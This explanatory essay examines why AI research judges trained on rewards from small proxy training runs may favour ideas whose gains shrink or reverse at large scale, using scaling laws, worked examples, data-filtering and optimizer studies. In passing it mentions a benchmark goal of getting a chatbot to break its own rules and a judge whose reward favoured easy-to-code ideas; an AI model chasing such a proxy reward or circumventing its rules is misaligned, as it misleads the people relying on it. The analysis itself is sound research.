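# How research judgment trained on small experiments can come to favour ideas that fail at large scale

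## Why research judgment is trained on small runs, and what could go wrong

In machine learning, research judgment is the ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth the computing power (compute) they would use. A team that trains language models has more candidate changes than it has the compute to test, such as a new optimizer, a different mix of training text or another arrangement of the layers, and many of them don't help. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call this skill research taste in *TasteVal*, a benchmark for it, and divide it into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They measure the experimental part as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the expert's compute has twice the expert's taste by this measure.

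Language models can now propose experiments and write the code for them quickly, but running the code is still slow and expensive. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a second model only to pick which of fifteen proposed solutions an automated research agent should run next. The agent then took roughly 15 hours to match the score it had reached in 24 hours without the second model. They used an off-the-shelf model and did not train it for the task. A *research judge*, by contrast, is a model trained to rank, score or propose research ideas.

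### How experimental results train a judge

The simplest research judge compares two ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) give the judge two competing methods and a research goal defined by a set of benchmarks, and it predicts which method scores higher. One such goal is getting a chatbot to break its own rules. Real results supply the right answer. On unpublished ideas the judge was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Wen and colleagues suggest using it to rank ideas or to reward other models during training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models on comparisons of this kind, using labelled examples and also reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat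 outputs that earned a high reward. Their approach beat GPT-4.1 with a retrieval system, which scored 51.4%, by more than 16 points.

A judge can also learn by proposing ideas. It writes down an idea, and a coding agent turns it into changes to a baseline training program. That program trains a small model and measures it, and the judge receives the measurement as its reward. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their judge this way in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. The judge earns nothing for an idea that merely sounds good, but it learns which ideas are good from runs of only one size.

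Most automated research agents still decide which ideas to keep by running every candidate, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). The paper also reports that the best predictions about research ideas come from models fine-tuned on past outcomes, so this approach requires running experiments too.

### Why the runs have to be small

A language model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token passes through the whole network, so compute grows with parameters times data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the rule c = 6pd, where c is the number of arithmetic operations, p the number of parameters and d the number of tokens. If parameters and data grow together, compute therefore grows with the square of model size. One run at 1 billion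 parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. (The sizes are rounded powers of two, so the steps in size are exactly 8, 32 and 256.)

Training a judge takes many experimental outcomes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experimental records to study how well models predict an idea's effect before anyone runs it. The records took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, about 65 hours each, even though the models in the pretraining experiments had only 100 to 190 million parameters. One set of 480 runs at 100 million parameters took 8,572 chip-hours. By the square rule, under which ten times the parameters takes 100 times the compute, the same set would take about 857,000 hours at 1 billion parameters and about 86 million at 10 billion. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026),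 in *AutoLLMResearch*, put the practical limit at around 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens. At that scale a single run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so a team can run only a few trials, which is enough to check an idea but too few to train a judge.

So the judge learns from *proxy runs*, which are small training runs that stand in for large ones. One of those 100-million-parameter runs, at about 18 chip-hours, is typical. The *target scale* is the amount of training compute someone intends to use the idea with. For example, a 9-billion-parameter model needs about 10²² operations if it reads twenty tokens per parameter. Benchmarks of research judgment have the same constraint. Each attempt in TasteVal gets 40 hours on a single H100, and Jaffe and Sherburn list this among the reasons their tasks may not represent frontier development.

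### Gains, slopes and crossovers

What connects a proxy run to the target scale, when anything does, is a *scaling law*: a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The most widely used form, which Lourie and colleagues credit Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with popularising, is

L = E + A/pᵅ + B/dᵝ

L is the loss after training, and E is the part that remains at any scale. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from runs of several sizes. If a team divides its compute, c, optimally between parameters and data, the loss above E falls in proportion to c^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both 0.3, that power is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above E.

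An idea's *gain* is how much it improves on the baseline at a stated amount of compute. If the baseline reaches a loss of 3.30 and the same program with the idea reaches 3.25 using the same compute, the gain is 0.05. The gain depends a good deal on the choice of baseline. Wang and colleagues describe a variant of the optimizer Muon that had mostly helped in other training set-ups. From those results, a simple predictor predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte (a unit of loss) in a set-up called Nanochat. Nanochat's baseline already used Muon, and the measured gain was −0.036.

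Loss units are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert an improvement in loss into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which an idea cuts the compute needed to match the baseline's performance. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a program that an automated agent discovered took 30 minutes to reach a loss that the reference program took 45.8 minutes to reach. If both programs use the hardware equally intensively, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.5. TasteVal's similarly named "compute multiplier" instead rates a researcher by how little experimenting they need. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 2.3 against the best human attempts.

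The *scale slope* is the change in an idea's gain for each tenfold increase in training compute. The invented figures below show three ideas with constant slopes, though real slopes may vary.

| Training compute (operations) | Gain of idea A | Gain of idea B | Gain of idea C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (proxy run) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
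| 10²¹ | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 10²² (target scale) | −0.020 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Idea A has a scale slope of −0.020, and idea B has one of +0.005. They swap rank at 10²⁰ operations, the amount of compute called their *crossover*. The proxy run uses less compute than this and the target scale uses more, so A and B are a *crossover pair*, meaning that their order in proxy runs is reversed at target scale. A team that trusted the proxy run would pick A and get a model worse than its baseline.

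An idea's scale slope in loss can be negative even when the idea saves the same fraction of compute at every size. Suppose its compute-equivalent gain is always 1.5, a saving of one third. Under the scaling law with exponents of 0.3, its gain in loss still shrinks by 29% with each tenfold increase in compute, because there is less reducible loss left to remove. The choice of units does not affect crossovers, because at any given amount of compute the idea with the lower loss also has the larger compute-equivalent gain.

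Reversals do occur in practice, though clear cases are harder to find than suggestive ones. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and then moved to one with 22 million. Removing mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images, raised the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but adding it raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent kept its old settings and didn't check them until a human prompted it to. The number of image classes had also increased from 10 to 100, which may explain the reversal better than the increase in parameters does.

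A judge has a *scale bias* if it systematically prefers ideas with low scale slopes to ideas that are equally good at the target scale. Ideas B and C in the table are the clearest example. They are equally good at the target scale, so a judge with no scale bias has no reason to prefer either. But C's gain in the proxy run is seven times B's, and a judge that has learned to favour ideas like C over ideas like B has a scale bias.

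### Sutton's lesson and Chung's curves

The worry about such a preference goes back to an argument about human researchers. In the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Most chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, systems that encoded facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term but later plateaus and even holds back further progress.

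Sutton's explanation is that researchers mostly work "as if the computation available to the agent were constant", which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve. That assumption is wrong for people, because compute keeps getting cheaper, but it is true during training for a research judge whose reward always comes from proxy runs of the same size.

Built-in knowledge of this kind is usually called *inductive bias*, an assumption about the solution that is built into a model or its training. For example, a convolutional network for images applies the same small filter at every position, which builds in the assumption that an edge can be detected the same way wherever it appears. Some inductive biases remain useful. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution but almost none of the other knowledge built into earlier systems.

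Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated the lesson with performance curves in a Stanford seminar lecture on 11 April 2024. *CS25 V4* (2024) lists the lecture as "Shaping the Future of AI from the History of Transformer". Chung's graph in *Stanford CS25* plots performance against compute. The method with more structure starts ahead and then flattens, while the method with less structure hardly works at first but later overtakes it. A third method, with even less structure, needs still more compute before it works at all. Some amount of structure is best at any given level of compute, so Chung did not conclude that researchers should always choose the least. The mistake is to leave the structure in place once compute has grown. People are rewarded for papers that add structure, and seldom for papers that remove it. For a judge trained on proxy runs, the most important consequence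 is Chung's point that "what is better in the long-term almost necessarily looks worse now".

The lecture's examples came from the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The original version had an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output, each with its own parameters. This design assumes that input and output are different kinds of thing, which is reasonable for translating English into German but less so for a chatbot, whose answer becomes part of the next input. Another example was bidirectional attention, which lets each word of the input draw on the words after it as well as those before. Chung recalled that it added perhaps 20 points on a question-answering test in 2018 but made little difference when colleagues tried later, larger models with and without it.

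This is weak evidence, as Chung acknowledged by calling the talk strongly opinionated and the experience with bidirectional attention highly anecdotal. The curves are a sketch without data. Sutton's cases are real, but they compare whole research programmes over decades, whereas a judge compares two changes to one training program. Many of these changes, such as a new learning-rate schedule, contain little human knowledge about language or images, so the bitter lesson doesn't clearly predict their slopes.

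### The claim, and two claims it resembles

The claim to test is that rewarding a research judge with gains from proxy runs gives it a scale bias. For this to happen, the ideas the judge sees must differ enough in scale slope that the proxy ranking is often wrong, not just for a few crossover pairs. The slope must also correlate with something the judge can recognise in an idea's description, such as added structure. If descriptions gave no clue to which ideas' gains shrink with scale, the judge could not learn to prefer those ideas, and its errors on crossover pairs would be scattered in both directions.

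Proxy runs are noisy. The same program trained twice from different random starting points gives two different losses. Careful experimenters know how to handle this. In TasteVal, the strongest human participants measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely took this precaution. But repeating runs would not help the team choosing between ideas A and B. With enough repeats, it would learn precisely that their gains at 10¹⁸ operations are 0.060 and 0.010, and would choose A with more confidence than before.

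Small runs evidently do carry information about somewhat larger ones. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to carefully tuned models of 4 to 34 million parameters and found that they extrapolated well to models about ten times larger. *Auto-Research Arena* retrained programs discovered with 10-minute runs for a full hour, and describes the transfer as "substantial but not indefinite", with some programs keeping their advantage. But both tests covered modest increases in scale. The longer runs lasted six times as long, and a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute, while going from a 100-million-parameter proxy run to a 10-billion-parameter model takes about ten thousand times the compute.

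## Why more small runs do not remove the bias

Averaging repeated proxy runs removes noise, so a team that distrusts its small experiments will naturally want more of them. Whether more runs help depends on how an idea's gain changes on the way to the target scale. The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in compute changes the gain by the same amount:

g(C) = a + b·log₁₀(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the compute of one proxy run and C is the compute at which someone uses the idea. When C equals C₀, the logarithm is zero, so a is the gain in proxy runs. The scale slope, b, is the change in the gain for each tenfold increase in compute. If the target scale is D tenfold increases above the proxy run, the gain there is a + bD. Going from 100 million to 10 billion parameters takes about 10,000 times as much compute, so D is about 4.

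### What averaging leaves behind

One proxy run returns a plus some noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose a judge sees n runs for one kind of idea and learns their average, â. That average is centred on a, with variance σ²/n. The judge has only seen runs of one size, so â is also its prediction for the target scale, and the prediction misses by

â − (a + bD) = (â − a) − bD

Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

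mean squared error = σ²/n + (bD)²

The variance term, σ²/n, shrinks as the runs accumulate. The bias term, (bD)², does not contain n at all. (If the n runs test different ideas of the same kind, the differences between those ideas add to σ², but the variance still shrinks with n.)

This example uses invented gains, in percentage points, for two kinds of idea. Structured ideas, which build in an assumption about the problem, gain 2 points at the proxy's compute, and that gain falls by 1 point with each tenfold increase in compute (a = 2, b = −1). General ideas gain nothing at the proxy's compute, but their gain rises by 0.5 points with each tenfold increase (a = 0, b = 0.5). The two gains are equal at about 21.5 times the proxy's compute. At 10,000 times, the gain is −2 for structured ideas and +2 for general ones. If the noise in one run has a standard deviation of 2 points, a team that tests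 one idea of each kind and keeps the apparent winner can expect the following results.

| Runs of each idea | Squared error, structured | Squared error, general | Chance of picking the eventual loser | Average gain of the pick at target scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 76% | −1.0 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 92% | −1.7 |
| 16 | 16.25 | 4.25 | 99.8% | −2.0 |
| No limit | 16 | 4 | 100% | −2.0 |

The predictions get slightly more accurate from row to row, but the choices get worse. With one run of each idea, noise sometimes hides the structured idea's lead, so the team picks the better idea by luck. With sixteen runs of each, this almost never happens. The average gain is negative in every row, so the team would do better by flipping a coin, which has an average gain of zero.

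Large surveys can have the same problem. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users that drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. In April its estimate had been no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 tracked the official figures well. For the structured ideas above, we can likewise convert biased proxy runs into an equivalent number of runs at the target scale. A single target-scale run with the same noise would have a squared error of 4, against 16 for unlimited proxy runs, so by this measure unlimited proxy runs are equivalent to a quarter of one large run.

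König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use two terms from the social sciences for the two parts of the error. Statistical validity means an estimate is reliable given the size of the sample, and a team can get it by training enough proxy models. External validity means the result holds for the training run the team cares about, which it can check only with larger runs. In one success they describe, the Chinese lab DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But DeepSeek was scaling up a single training recipe, whereas a research judge has to compare different recipes, and König and colleagues report that predictions fail more often in such comparisons.

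### The same problem in loss curves

Scaling laws can produce a nearly straight line like the one in the formula. Let the baseline's loss be 1.00·C^−0.050 and the loss with some idea be 0.97·C^−0.045, where C is compute measured in units of one proxy run and both losses exclude the part that remains at any scale. The loss with the idea starts lower but falls a little more slowly as compute grows. Its ratio to the baseline's loss is 0.97·C^0.005, and the logarithm of that ratio rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The idea's percentage gain therefore falls in an almost straight line, by about 1.15 points per tenfold increase.

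To convert this to compute-equivalent gain, find the compute C′ at which the idea matches the loss the baseline reaches with C:

0.97·C′^−0.045 = C^−0.050, which gives C/C′ = 1.97·C^−0.111

| Compute, in proxy runs | Baseline loss | Loss with the idea | Difference in loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 3.0% better | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 1.9% better | 1.52 |
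| 100 | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.7% better | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.4% worse | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.641 | 1.6% worse | 0.71 |

The curves cross near C = 440. Ten times the compute lowers the baseline's loss by only 11%, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. An idea that is 3% better in a proxy run therefore appears to halve the compute needed for training. At 10,000 times the proxy run's compute, the same idea needs 41% more compute than the baseline to reach the same loss.

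A million runs at C = 1 would measure the 0.97 very precisely but give no information about the exponent. Runs at two sizes would, but the prediction is noisier. If a team tests an idea at C = 1 and C = 10 and extends the straight line to C = 10,000, its prediction is four times the second result minus three times the first, so the variance is 4² + 3² = 25 times that of a single result. If the line really is straight, the remaining error is noise, and more runs reduce it. In practice the line may not be straight enough. When Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the sizes tested but diverged further out, because estimates of the loss that remains at any scale varied widely between samples. Poor tuning of the small models can also create a slope that isn't real.

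### When the ranking survives and when it reverses

A team choosing between ideas can tolerate wrong estimates of their gains if it ranks the ideas correctly. The idea that leads in proxy runs stays ahead as long as its lead is larger than D times its disadvantage in slope. This always holds when all slopes are equal or when every gain shrinks in the same proportion, as it does for ideas with constant compute-equivalent gains. If these ideas' gains in loss shrink by 29% per tenfold step, as with exponents of 0.3, only a quarter of each gain is left after four steps. A judge trained on proxy runs would then overstate every gain fourfold but still rank the ideas correctly.

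That ranking has to include the baseline, with a gain and slope of zero. If every idea's gain shrinks by 1.2 points between the proxy runs and the target scale, the ideas keep their order, but one that gained 1 point in the proxy runs ends up 0.2 points below the baseline.

A survey can rank places more accurately without estimating their levels any better. In March 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 16 points across US states, and its ranking of the states barely agreed with the official one (a rank correlation of 0.31). By May the overestimate was at least as large, but the rank correlation had risen to 0.78. A bias can even improve a ranking. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) studied how online businesses choose quick metrics to stand in for slow ones. The usual score for such a metric has a known bias because the quick and slow measurements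 come from the same customers. In simulations built from 262 real experiments, the biased score ordered two metrics correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the score with the strongest correction. The bias happened to be largest for the best metrics, so it widened the gaps between them and the rest.

Some pairs of ideas will swap places if slopes vary from one idea to the next. When that variation has nothing to do with their gains in proxy runs, the result is a limit on accuracy. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect. For proxy runs their formula becomes

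quality = ρ / √(1 + σ²/(n·Var(a)))

where Var(a) is the variance of the true proxy gains across ideas, and ρ is the correlation between those gains and the true gains at target scale. More runs bring the denominator down to 1, so quality rises to ρ and stops there. Suppose that gains in proxy runs have a standard deviation of 1 across ideas, slopes have one of 0.25, the two are unrelated and both follow a bell curve. Over four tenfold steps ρ is then 0.71. If the noise in one run also has a standard deviation of 1, one run of each idea orders 67% of pairs correctly, sixteen runs order 74%, and no number of runs does better than 75%. A quarter of all pairs are crossover pairs, but the idea with the larger proxy gain is still the better bet.

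A whole class of preferences reverses only if a and b have a strong enough negative relationship. Let k be the average change in the slope, b, for each extra point of gain in proxy runs, a. Each extra point changes the gain at target scale by 1 + kD on average, so the preference reverses when k is below −1/D. With D = 4, the threshold is −0.25. In the example, a rises by 2 and b falls by 1.5 from general to structured ideas, so k is −0.75 and each extra point of gain in proxy runs goes with a gain two points lower at target scale. When compute-equivalent gains are constant, k is still negative, but at about −0.19 over the same four steps it is above the threshold, so the ranking stays the same.

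As with any scale bias, the relation must also hold across features the judge can see in an idea's description. A milder bias can arise without a reversal, as long as those features predict the slope, which is how an idea's gain changes with scale. Among ideas that are equally good at the target scale, those with lower slopes must have had larger gains in proxy runs, so a judge trained on those runs learns to favour their features.

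In a well-known case from medicine, a whole class of treatments failed this way. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent premature heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden death. A trial gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. But *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial stopped early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early with excess deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* adds that doctors later extended the warning to heart conditions the trial had not covered, so evidence of a reversal can also be applied too broadly.

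Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines its main form as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate measure, a better surrogate value improves the real outcome, and yet the treatment makes the real outcome worse. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites a result by VanderWeele (2013) that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not rule this out. Similarly, a good overall correlation between small and large results does not show that proxy runs are reliable for any particular kind of idea. The analogy is imperfect because a proxy run measures the same loss as the large run, whereas heartbeats and deaths are different quantities. Reversals should therefore be rarer with proxy runs.

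### What a biased reward does to training

Training moves a judge's parameters in many small steps, each along an estimated gradient, the direction that seems to improve its reward fastest. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, treat each estimate as the true gradient plus bias and noise, and prove how different kinds of bias affect training. If the bias is always smaller than the true gradient by some fixed proportion, training still reaches the right solution, but more slowly. If the bias stays the same size while the true gradient shrinks, training can stop at a distance from the solution that depends on the size of the bias. A large enough bias can send training the wrong way indefinitely. In their example, the true slope is always between -1 and 1 and the bias subtracts 2, so the estimated slope is always negative and every step goes the same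 way, even after passing the solution.

These cases affect training roughly as they affect rankings. A common method of reinforcement learning scores each proposal against the average of its group, so overstating every gain by the same amount does not change the scores. But suppose a group contains equal numbers of structured and general ideas from the example. Relative to the group's average, structured ideas would score +1 and general ideas −1 in proxy runs, but −2 and +2 at the target scale. On average, updates that compare the two kinds would therefore train the judge to favour structured ideas, which do worse at the target scale.

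Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of analysis to agents that carry out machine-learning research. To save compute, they replaced the real result of each experiment with a language model's prediction of it, and split the prediction's error into bias and noise. Their upper bound on how far the trained agent falls short of the best possible score has three parts. The first shrinks as training goes on, the second depends on noise and shrinks with smaller training steps, and the third depends on the square of the largest bias. Neither longer training nor smaller steps reduce the third part. Biased predictions may do less damage than this upper bound allows, but in their experiments, correcting the bias alone raised scores by 2.2 to 2.8 percentile points, compared with 0.9 to 1.7 for reducing the noise alone.

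Yang and colleagues treat the result of a real run as the truth. But when a judge evaluates ideas meant for a much larger scale, the real result of a small proxy run already contains the bias.

### Why a learned preference does more harm than one misleading run

A misleading run affects one decision, and the next run may err in the other direction, but a judge's preference for structured ideas also affects decisions about ideas that nobody has run. Suppose a team adopts ten structured ideas on the judge's advice and their effects add up. At the target scale, the team's result is 20 points below its baseline, while a team that picked at random between structured and general ideas would on average match its baseline.

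If the judge also proposes ideas, training changes which ideas it proposes. If each round of training tripled the odds of a structured idea against a general one, a batch of 128 proposals, evenly split at first, would contain 32 general ideas after one round, about 13 after two and fewer than 5 after three. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such narrowing follows from maximising average reward, even without noise or poor exploration, because the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes keeps growing.

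Si and colleagues trained a model on the results of small language-model runs and saw its proposals narrow. Two common ideas, swapping one normalisation layer for another and averaging the model's parameters during training, made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. The average reward rose, but the best reward in each round did not. This is evidence of narrowing but not of scale bias. Programs that crashed earned no reward, so the reward favoured ideas that were easy to code, and Si and colleagues did not test whether any of the ideas worked at a larger scale.

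Narrowing cuts off the evidence that could correct a mistake. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*: learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Because they avoid options they underestimate, they don't discover the error, as they would by retrying an option they overestimate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who still try the underestimated options, but less often.

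The effect can arise without any noise when a learner generalises from features. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) had 101 people decide which of sixteen kinds of cartoon bee to take honey from. Only bees with a particular pair of features were dangerous, and each kind of bee always gave the same result. People who saw the result only when they approached a hive later chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for people who saw every result. Many in the less accurate group seemed to rely on one feature of the pair, and so avoided harmless bees that shared it. In a computer simulation of the task, a learner that received just as many results, but for bees chosen at random, did not develop the bias, so the cause was which results the learner saw rather than how few it saw.

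A research judge trained on small runs lacks the results of large ones. Another proxy run of a general idea would only show a gain near zero again. If the team runs the judge's top-ranked ideas at the target scale and trains it on the outcomes, this corrects the bias in the original example. Structured ideas score −2, below the 0 the judge predicts for general ideas, so it switches to general ideas. But the bias can last indefinitely if structured ideas have a slope of −0.25, so that they gain 1 point at the target scale. The large runs then lower the judge's estimate for structured ideas from 2 to 1, which is still above the 0 it predicts for general ideas. It keeps recommending structured ideas, and nobody finds out that general ideas would have gained 2 unless the team also gives some large runs to ideas the judge ranked low.

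## Ideas whose advantage shrinks or reverses with scale

The last section used invented slopes. Measured slopes are scarce because measuring one requires training models of several sizes to test the same idea. Researchers have done this often enough to learn something about training-data filters, optimizers, and architectures with built-in assumptions, and filters show the clearest reversal.

### Filtering the training data

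Language models learn mostly from web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A lot of this text is spam, boilerplate or gibberish, so teams usually filter it before training. A filter encodes human knowledge about what good text looks like, and in small experiments a sensible filter usually helps.

The first careful evidence that this help can run out came from models that match images with captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) tested a popular filter on 128 million image–caption pairs, keeping the 10% whose captions fit their images best. In training runs of 128 million examples, the filter raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tasks. Past 450 million examples, the unfiltered pairs gave the better model. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, and it learns less from a pair with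 every repetition. In runs of 32 million examples, keeping only the top 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but in runs of 640 million examples the order was reversed. All the models were the same size, so the twentyfold increase in compute came entirely from longer training.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) also varied model size. They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection and applied five standard filters to the pool.

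| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many duplicated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
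| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates or text that a classifier rates as poor | 2.1% | 14 million |

Across the study, they trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for varying lengths of time and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text, a test that should have favoured the filters. The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six datasets with little compute, but the best with the most compute. From 330 million parameters up, it beat all five filters after enough training steps, and larger models reached that point sooner. At 15 million parameters, it still trailed the first four filters in the table after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the pool, and showed no sign of catching up.

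These experiments simulate a team with more compute than text. Mohri and colleagues look for the lowest loss a dataset can give across all model sizes and training lengths. Training on 10 billion tokens in total takes about 115 passes over the 87 million RefinedWeb tokens, but only 15 over the full pool. To test whether the strictest filter lost only because it left so little text, they also tried it with 100 million tokens instead of 14 million. Large models still did better on the unfiltered pool.

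Repetition cannot fully explain this, since the smallest model repeated its data as often as any other and still did better with filters. Model capacity seems to explain the rest. Mohri and colleagues added junk to the pool, in one version by shuffling the words of extra documents. Shuffled documents always hurt the 15-million-parameter model. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled documents in the pool than without them, except when the pool had eight times as much junk as real text. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model can apparently use that without the rest interfering.

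They prove a simple version of this for a linear network. Suppose the data, good and bad together, contain ρ independent patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, and the network has room for r of them. Its lowest possible loss, beyond unavoidable noise, is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²_ρ

Every pattern a small network has to leave out adds to its error, so junk can do harm by crowding out something useful. Once r reaches ρ, the network has room for every pattern and the junk adds no error. This result applies only to junk that a model can tell apart from good text. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough documents that look reliable but state falsehoods would harm a model of any size. In a brief check on four academic subjects, they found at least ten times as many documents supporting the right answer to a question as contradicting it.

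Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered text with RefinedWeb for pools of up to 10 billion tokens and found that larger pools needed more compute to reach the crossover, which matters for a team that can use the whole web. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through a 2-billion-token pool and ten through the 10-billion-token pool. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the compute needed rose from about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to 6 × 10²⁰, a 150-fold increase for a pool 15 times as large. An 80-million-parameter model had a crossover with the smallest pool but none with the largest.

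They then extrapolated to all 240 trillion tokens in two ways, once by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once by assuming four passes through the data. Both put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. The extrapolation is long, since the full collection is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool they tested, and its implications are strange. At 10³⁰ operations, the first assumption implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 40 passes through the data, and the second implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. But even if the crossover estimate is too high by a factor of a hundred, filters like RefinedWeb still help at the scale of today's largest runs.

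The amount of compute at which the filter's gain reverses depends on how much text a team has. A judge that learned from proxy runs to favour filters would give good advice to a lab with the whole web and bad advice to one training a large model on a medical archive or a language with little text. Proxy runs too short to repeat any text will look the same at both labs. The second lab could shrink its pool of text along with its model, so that the proxy run repeats text as often as the real one will. That would help, but a very small model might never show the crossover, however many times it was trained on the data.

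### The dispute over optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. AdamW, the standard choice for about a decade, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's weights as a matrix and adjust them together. Muon, for example, evens out each update so that no single direction in the matrix dominates. Researchers usually report an optimizer's gain as a speedup, which is the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimizer needs. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to tokens, so the speedup is a compute-equivalent gain, except that it leaves out the extra time each step takes.

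Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) traced many of these claims to a weak baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. They tuned AdamW and ten rivals setting by setting on models of up to 520 million parameters, and extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. No rival was then more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best rivals' speedup fell from 1.4 at 130 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion, which took about 85 times as much compute. At the largest size, Muon, one of the rivals, still had a lower loss than AdamW but no longer scored better on benchmarks. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and about 20 tokens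 per parameter, which would make the two a crossover pair. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage of Adam, AdamW's predecessor, over plain stochastic gradient descent stayed constant as scale increased.

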